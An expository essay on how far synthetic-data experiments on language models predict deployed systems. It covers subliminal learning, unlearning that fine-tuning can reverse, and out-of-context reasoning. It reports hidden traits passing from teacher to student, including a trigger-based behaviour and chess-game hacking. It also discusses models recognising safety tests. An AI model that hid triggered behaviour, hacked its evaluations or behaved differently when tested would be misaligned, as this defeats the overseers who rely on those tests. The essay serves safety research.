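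A network with one hidden weight *w* shows why. Suppose its digit output is 2*wx*, its extra output is 3*wx*, and training moves the teacher's *w* from 1 to 1.1. A student that starts at *w* = 3 can match the teacher's extra output only by moving to 1.1, which also corrects its digit output. If the student's extra output were −3*wx* instead, it would settle at −1.1 and its digit output would have the wrong sign. Li and colleagues later found that digit students scored 9.5% when their starting weights differed from the teacher's, compared with 75% when they were the same. The students with different starting weights presumably had different output layers too, which would explain the failure. But Brockers and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, whose extra outputs are separate from their class outputs, whereas a language model uses one output layer for both numbers and animals.

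### How much gets through

The theorem does not specify the size of the effect, which turned out to matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in language models when they fine-tuned all the weights, which is the case the theorem describes most directly. With LoRA adapters, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, where rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each block of weights. The effect also mostly vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They concluded that the phenomenon was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

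Feng and colleagues traced the first two results to the training settings. Nief's team had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, but the theorem gives no basis for predicting that the fully fine-tuned student would acquire the preference with about 20 times more data.

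In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a theory for predicting which preferences will transfer. They measured the average change that an instruction such as "you love cats" makes to a model's internal activity, then added that change, called a steering vector, to the model without the instruction. Across 16 animals in Qwen, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when the vector alone produced it more strongly (correlation 0.75). Preferences for four animals on which the vector had no effect did not transfer. Feng's and Tang's teams have each since produced subliminal learning with plain gradient descent, contradicting Blank and colleagues' claim that it needs an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight.

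Li and colleagues used the digit network to make a prediction about language models. They argue that noise images pass on more than real digit images because noise exercises more of the network, so random tokens should carry a preference better than ordinary text. In Qwen, the rate of "cat" answers was 91% with prompts of random numbers, 63% with gibberish and 34% with medical questions. Both kinds of random prompt produced higher rates than the medical questions, as predicted. But gibberish seems at least as unconstrained as numbers, and the theory included no measure that would have ranked the two beforehand.

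### A skill that nobody could have read about

The theorem's boldest prediction is that skills pass on too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls* with a small network whose random weights turn four whole numbers into four others, a function that could not have been in a language model's pretraining text. They fine-tuned a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples, until its predictions explained 92% of the variance in the right answers. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed everything that contained digits or words used in the task, and trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on what remained.

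The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance. The best linear formula, fitted to the true examples, explained 27%, so the student had learned some of the function's curvature from text about other things. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled words, without the probabilities, explained none of the variance, though it learned to answer with four numbers. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

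This supports the theorem's broad scope and is evidence that steering vectors are not a full explanation. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a vector for the task that did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs from outside the training distribution, it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with 29% for the student.

They also tested traits closer to what safety researchers worry about. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its numbers used French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. In a chess game that a model can win only by hacking, students of a cheating teacher tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

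### Knowledge that survives its removal

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge, such as how to make weapons, from a trained model. Existing unlearning methods make a model stop showing the knowledge, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. This may be because the model's outputs still differ from those of a model that lacks the knowledge. If so, a model whose outputs matched should not regain the knowledge after a little fine-tuning.

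*Omniscaling to MNIST* recounts that two members of the team tried the idea on digits first because language models were slow to pretrain. They took a network that knew all ten digits and trained it until its outputs were almost equal to those of a network that had learned only 0 and 1. When they then retrained both networks on the digits 2 to 9, the first network learned them much faster, so its weights still held knowledge that its outputs did not show.

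Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, then ran the test on language models they had pretrained themselves. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on only the English. Next they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, the bilingual model recovered its Korean far faster than the oracle learned the language. A newly initialised network that had been trained to match the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the oracle's training data had no multiplication or division.

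The digit result counts as a forecast because it came before the language-model result, which could have turned out differently. The forecast wasn't blind, since the team already suspected that fine-tuning can't remove knowledge, and other researchers had shown that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse. Researchers already knew that imperfect imitation fails. The digit experiment showed that near-perfect imitation fails too, and this finding carried over to language models.

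Early in the project, the team had also become convinced of a remedy, which is to suppress the knowledge and then train a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. In the English and Korean models, this made Korean much harder to recover, even when the suppressed model was the product of ordinary unlearning and not an oracle. Training from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it with its own earlier outputs:

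$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network is lost. Larger values of α made the knowledge harder to recover, but the network then took more computation to repair. The strongest setting matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

The method worked less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge became harder to recover, but the average score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 4.88%, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they did too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. They also had no copy of Gemma that had never learned this material, so the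 only comparisons with a model that never learned the removed knowledge come from networks they trained themselves.

The remedy relies on the same fact as subliminal learning. A student whose weights are unrelated to its teacher's copies the teacher's behaviour but picks up little else. In Tang's results, weak traces of a preference still passed between unrelated models. Before anyone relies on the method for dangerous material, it is worth testing whether traces of suppressed knowledge can pass too.

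### Chatbots that exist only on paper

A model might also change its behaviour because of information about itself in its training text. If that text describes a safety test, the model could pass the test by recognising it and behave differently afterwards. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) studies one ability this would require, which is acting on information from training that the prompt doesn't repeat. The paper calls this out-of-context reasoning. The facts used in the experiments were invented, as in the reversal-curse experiments.

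The facts described fictitious chatbots. A document might state that a certain chatbot always replies in German. The test is whether a model fine-tuned on such descriptions, with no examples of the behaviour, replies in German when it plays that chatbot. To the researchers' surprise, language models of the time could pass such tests.

Berglund and colleagues ran this experiment before the behaviour it was meant to warn about had appeared. They hoped that measuring the ability in models of increasing size would help predict when models become aware of their own situation. The experiment is hard to score as a forecast, because success on invented chatbots doesn't imply a date or model size at which a real model would recognise a real test.

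By 2026, researchers routinely used invented documents to give a model a trait. In the experiments with full probabilities, Tang and colleagues had a Qwen model write documents that presented the bear as the animal people love most. Pythia models fine-tuned on these documents then favoured bears themselves. This test is easier than Berglund's because a model that merely links "love" with "bear" would pass it, whereas replying in German requires turning a description into an action.

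The wording of the documents affected the students' preferences in ways that a developer who tested only the teacher would have mispredicted. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its students'.

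## What must hold for a conclusion to reach a deployed system

A deployed system is more than a trained network. It also includes the developer's later training and instructions, the tools the model can use, and the conversation so far. To apply a result from synthetic data to such a system, a researcher relies on five premises:

1. The theory's assumptions hold in real training.
2. Researchers can measure the same quantity in the real model.
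3. The mechanism stays the same at a larger scale.
4. Other skills that the model learns at the same time do not interfere.
5. Later training, tools and long conversations do not undo the effect.

If each premise had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. The conclusion could still be true when a premise fails, because the real model may behave the same way for another reason, but the synthetic experiment would no longer be good evidence for it.

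### How each premise can fail

Real training can depart from a theory's assumptions mildly or completely. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which an experimental population can differ from the one policymakers care about. For invented facts, the mildest difference is in frequency, since few real facts appear 1,000 times. A more serious difference is in strength, if a model learns less from an exposure in a batch of varied web text than from one among biographies. The most serious is in structure, where real training lacks the mechanism altogether. Researchers can correct for frequency by recalculating with real figures, but only if strength and structure match. Shen and colleagues' objection to the regression experiments, that ordinary pretraining doesn't reward learning from prompts, concerns structure. The best check is to measure the assumption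 in real text, as Cagnetta and colleagues did for the correlations between distant tokens.

Some quantities exist only in a synthetic data generator, such as the number of training tasks in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. When a quantity does have a counterpart in a real model, its measured value may depend on how the researcher words the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, warns that a causal claim often holds only for one exact wording, and that researchers rarely try others. Researchers can reduce this risk by first testing a measure on synthetic data, where they know the right answer, and then using several wordings on the real model.

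Engineers who test ship models have long had to deal with the effects of scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains, the water resistance of a ship is not simply 100 times that of its 1:100 model, and the true relation takes a careful study to find. In a neural network, more data can even change which solution the training finds. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Among competing solutions, it favours the one with the lowest value of approximately

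$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 50. The simple solution wins until 0.001*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, at about 670,000 examples. An experiment with 100,000 examples would find one mechanism and a run with a million would find the other. Gradient descent may not follow this rule, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar trade-off between fit and complexity in trained transformers.

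Researchers can check for such changes by repeating an experiment at several model sizes and looking for a trend. For example, GDN2's lead over GLA5 without Canon layers shrank at each larger size. But a trend may not continue beyond the largest model tested. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used models with up to 12 billion parameters and cautions that larger ones may behave in qualitatively different ways.

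Interference from other skills can be indirect. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To form a question from "the dog that can bark has slept", English speakers move "has", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that had learned to move the first auxiliary would wrongly move "can". In the training questions, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave the right answer. The models also practised copying statements unchanged, and the structure of those statements determined which rule they learned for questions. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can bark", all 50 runs failed to learn the English rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. Researchers can look for such effects by adding ordinary text to the synthetic data,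 as Gu and colleagues did with invented biographies.

Later training can change a behaviour without changing the ability behind it. OpenAI's two models, for example, had similar recall but very different rates of fabrication. Giving a model tools can have the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until Filbry and colleagues let it run code. Simulated tools are easier to study than real ones, but *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated tools and planned faults leave out real users, outside services and actions with side effects. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers also become part of its input, so small errors can build up, as may have happened in Falck's longer continuations.

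Measuring the effect after each training stage would show where it weakens. Developers sometimes isolate a stage for other reasons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning on only synthetic tool-use tasks, without long written reasoning. Scores on other tool-use benchmarks rose substantially, whereas training only on coding and search did not raise them. This is good evidence that the synthetic tasks caused the gain, but not that the gain would be the same in the full training process.

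### The extrapolator's circle

Checking these premises raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Scientists study a stand-in, such as a rat, because they can't run the experiment on people. To justify applying the result to people, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant respects. But if they knew enough about people to establish that, they might not need the experiment on rats.

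Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Scientists first work out the mechanism in the stand-in, step by step, and then compare only the steps where the target is most likely to differ. Late steps are especially useful, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects what comes later. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the next phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the rats. Researchers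 could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without exposing anyone to the poison.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle, because the comparison needed studies of human tissue, which made the rat studies redundant. But they also point out that one of the key human studies used only blood samples. Blood samples alone could not have established that the poison causes cancer, so the rat studies still contributed something.

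Their other objection, that scientists may miss a path that bypasses the steps they compare, is harder to answer. For example, certain heart drugs prevented the extra heartbeats that doctors thought led to sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking two of these drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected.

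Arora and colleagues used something close to Steel's method when they added attention to a real language model only at repeated tokens. This tested one step of their theory without their having to understand the rest of the network. The method can still miss a path, because networks with the same outputs can compute them differently. All the question-forming models scored 100% on questions like those in training, whichever rule they had learned. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the same point about machine learning in science, where many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations. A match at a late step is therefore reassuring only for the kinds of input researchers have tested.

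Steel's method also works better for explaining an effect than for forecasting one. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been eating the poison and developing cancer. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to give out mosquito nets in a place that has never had them. Some people may use the nets for fishing, and no existing data from the place can show how many will. Explaining why a preference passed between two existing models is like the aflatoxin case, while predicting whether a future model will recognise a safety test is like the mosquito net case. Researchers who have an open model can at least introduce the suspected cause in a copy of it, but they still have to assume that the future model will resemble the copy.

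### When a distorted model can be trusted

Every generator distorts real text. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) treats deliberate distortion as a normal part of science, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind of idealisation needs its own justification. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify to make calculation easier and expect to restore the details later, as with the identical tree shapes in Cagnetta and Wyart's grammar. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the causes that matter most, as in the example with a careful and a careless source. In the third kind, they use several models that contradict each other, each for a different purpose. Research on scaling laws does something similar, with separate models based on skills, nested grammar and the softmax.

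Scientists can justify a Galilean simplification by restoring details and checking that the result survives. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that scientists only have to compare a model with a somewhat more realistic one, in reply to critics who object that nobody can restore every detail. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added it, which refined the predicted energy levels and still gave Bohr's results for a slow electron. This helped to justify Bohr's simplification, although physicists still knew nothing about the inside of the proton. Similarly, a researcher can let the trees in a grammar vary in shape without describing all of English.

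Omitting even a small detail from the generator can change the result abruptly. Suppose the careful source from the earlier example makes an error in 0.1% of its statements and the careless source in 50%. One false statement lowers the odds in favour of the careful source from 4:1 to 0.008:1. Each true statement then roughly doubles them, so after seven true statements the careful source is again the more likely one. If a researcher simplifies the generator so that the careful source never errs, a single false statement rules that source out, and a model trained on the resulting data should never again treat it as the more likely one, however many true statements follow.

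Applying a conclusion from a minimalist generator to a deployed system requires evidence that the causes the generator omits make little difference. Resemblance alone is weak evidence. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* discusses the view that analogies should rest on shared relations rather than a list of shared features. For a generator, matching the word frequencies of English is a shared feature. There would be a shared relation if changing the same property of the text changed a model's behaviour in the same way in the synthetic and real settings.

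Philosophers also disagree about whether an experiment on one system can confirm a claim about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to learn about black holes from very cold gases that obey similar equations. Some philosophers argue that such experiments can, under certain conditions, raise the probability of a claim about black holes. Paul Bartha argues that an analogy can only make a claim plausible enough to deserve a serious prior probability, because scientists already knew of the similarity. That seems right about the similarity, but the outcome of a new experiment is new information. If a theory's assumptions may hold in both systems, a failure in one should lower confidence that the theory holds in the other, and a success should raise it.

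### Should a good idea work on handwritten digits?

Alex Cloud, who co-led the work on subliminal learning, proposes a much simpler test in *Omniscaling to MNIST*. Future AI may look very different from today's, so a method meant to work on it should not depend on the details of current language models. It should work at every scale, including on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Researchers should therefore work out what a new idea would mean for digits and try it there first. They should drop it if it fails. If it works, it might be a good idea, and they should move on to more realistic experiments.

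Speed is a large part of the appeal of experiments on digits. Cloud's code trains 256 networks on digits in 15 seconds on one GPU. Cloud also credits digits with an early success for gradient routing, a method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. The first experiment worked within hours of the idea, and the team later extended the method to language models.

Cloud nonetheless says the underlying assumption is false, because a good learner exploits patterns specific to its subject, and language has patterns that images of digits lack. Some properties appear only in large models, so researchers can't use a digit classifier to study introspection or the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Some methods, such as giving instructions in English, also work only on large models. Cloud thinks the test is less useful if powerful AI comes from scaling up language models,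 because today's models would then be good evidence about future ones.

A commenter on the essay objected that digits are too easy. Logistic regression, a basic statistical method, can classify them, so a network trained on them may not be doing anything interesting. Researchers who begin with digits will discard the many good ideas that work only on harder problems. Many other ideas work only on very easy datasets. The commenter recommended slightly harder datasets, which still take only seconds to train on.

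For example, in the research on subliminal learning, Cloud's test would have rejected liminal training, the defence that worked better in small language models than on digits. The original associative recall task misled researchers in the opposite way, by making gated convolutions look as good as attention. Cloud's test is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to try first when there are many ideas, but failing it is a poor reason to abandon an idea that depends on language. Cloud also suggests using small collections of stories, such as SimpleStories, which would be a better first step for most of the theories covered here.

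### Practices that strengthen the inference

Researchers can make a more convincing case that a conclusion carries over to a deployed system by publishing their prediction before the test. In 2026, the team behind Marin, an open project for developing language models, did this for a model with 129 billion parameters, forecasting a final loss of 2.252 before training began (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower, but whether the forecasting method succeeded depends on the margin of error. A prediction from a synthetic dataset should state the measure, the expected value and the range of results that would count as a failure. If it concerns an average over several tasks, it should also state how to combine their results.

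Another good practice is to move from the generator to real text in small steps, changing one thing at a time. A researcher might first train a larger network on the same synthetic data, then mix in ordinary text, then replace the invented facts with real ones, and finally add the later stages of training. If the effect disappears, the last change is the likely cause. Tang and colleagues did something similar by varying their models' initial weights and training data separately. The experiments on large transformers with Canon layers, by contrast, changed two things at once. Changing one thing at a time can still miss interactions, because two changes that are harmless separately may cancel the effect when combined, and five differences between a synthetic experiment and a real model can occur in 32 combinations.

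Researchers should put rival theories to the same test. Before running it, they can write down what each theory predicts and choose a condition in which the predictions differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this by measuring grammar as well as performance on general benchmarks, since the benchmark results alone would have fitted both theories.

The test must also be able to show a difference between models. If every model scores near chance, as on the two-step birth-year questions, the researcher needs easier questions or a measure that registers partial success, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Testing a range of difficulties is safer than choosing one. Random variation can also obscure differences. On the nested arithmetic task, Allen-Zhu found that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, and reduced this noise by comparing designs across several model sizes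 and amounts of data.

Averaging over training runs can also hide differences between them. When Qin and colleagues mixed copied statements of both kinds, the stable runs ended with either 100% or 0% on questions that distinguished the two rules, depending on the random seed, so an average of 50% would describe none of those models. A developer usually trains a large model only once, so if half the small runs learn a rule, the sensible forecast is that the large model has an even chance of learning it, not that it will apply the rule half the time.

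### How much two results should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much these practices can matter. Suppose a researcher gives a theory about a real model a probability of 0.30. The theory predicts a certain result on synthetic data with probability 0.95, but its rivals also predict that result 60% of the time. The experiment succeeds, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.60} = 0.40$$

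The researcher then derives a number for the real model and publishes it. If the theory is right, the measured value has an 80% chance of falling within the stated margin, and if it is wrong, a 10% chance. The value falls within the margin:

$$\frac{0.404 \times 0.80}{0.404 \times 0.80 + 0.596 \times 0.10} = 0.84$$

These inputs are invented, but the pattern is general. The synthetic success added only 10 percentage points because it was also likely under the rival theories. Without it, the result on the real model would still have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.77. A synthetic failure would have changed the probability much more, from 0.30 to 0.05, because a theory that fails under its own assumptions is probably wrong. In this example, the synthetic experiment is most useful for eliminating bad theories before anyone pays for a large test.

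The final probability also depends on how likely the rival theories were to give the same number. If someone later shows that this chance was 40%, the same two results support a probability of only 0.58. Something like this could happen with the TinyStories and WikiText exponents if Liu and Gore's softmax theory turns out to explain them. The calculation also treats the two tests as independent once we know whether the theory is true. If one mistake, such as a faulty measurement method, could produce both matches, the second result should count for less.

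### What outsiders cannot check

Researchers outside a company can check few of the five premises for a commercial model. They usually don't know its training text, its size or the stages of its later training, and the company may replace the model or change its instructions while they study it.

| Premise | Paid access only | Open weights | Open weights, data and stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold in training | Cannot check | Mostly cannot check | Measure them in the text |
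| Same quantity measurable | From answers, sometimes with partial probabilities | Exact probabilities and internal activity | The same, plus counts from the text |
| Scale keeps the mechanism | Compare the sizes on sale, if known | Compare the released sizes | Compare sizes trained on the same text |
| Other skills do not interfere | Cannot check | Give copies further training | Train small models on altered text |
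| Later stages do not undo the effect | Test only the finished product | Compare earlier and final versions, if both are available | Test after each stage |

With paid access, researchers can still show that a system did something on a particular occasion. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that separates such existence proofs from general claims. Reporting that a model gave a harmful answer on one occasion is an existence proof, but attributing a trait to the model or expecting the behaviour to recur is a general claim that needs further justification.

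A single counterexample can refute a general rule even if the result doesn't carry over to other models. The digit network matched the outputs of a network that had never learned the missing digits, yet it relearned them quickly. This refutes the rule that matching outputs prove the knowledge is gone. It gives developers a reason to test their own models, though it can't establish that a particular commercial model still holds dangerous knowledge.

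Reassurance requires much more, because anyone who concludes from synthetic experiments that a deployed system won't pick up a hidden preference, or won't regain removed knowledge, has to defend all five premises for that system. Ordinary testing is not a substitute for this, since models with equal scores can generalise differently outside the tests, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out. They argue that safety therefore needs a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure, and they discuss the opposing views that such a theory is unnecessary or out of reach.

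Companies have the data and intermediate models that outsiders lack, so they can run most of the missing checks. A company that bases a safety claim on synthetic experiments could publish its predictions before training, report the predicted effect after each later training stage, and let an outside group repeat the measurements on the deployed version. If the training text must stay secret, the group could examine it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the theory's assumptions held.
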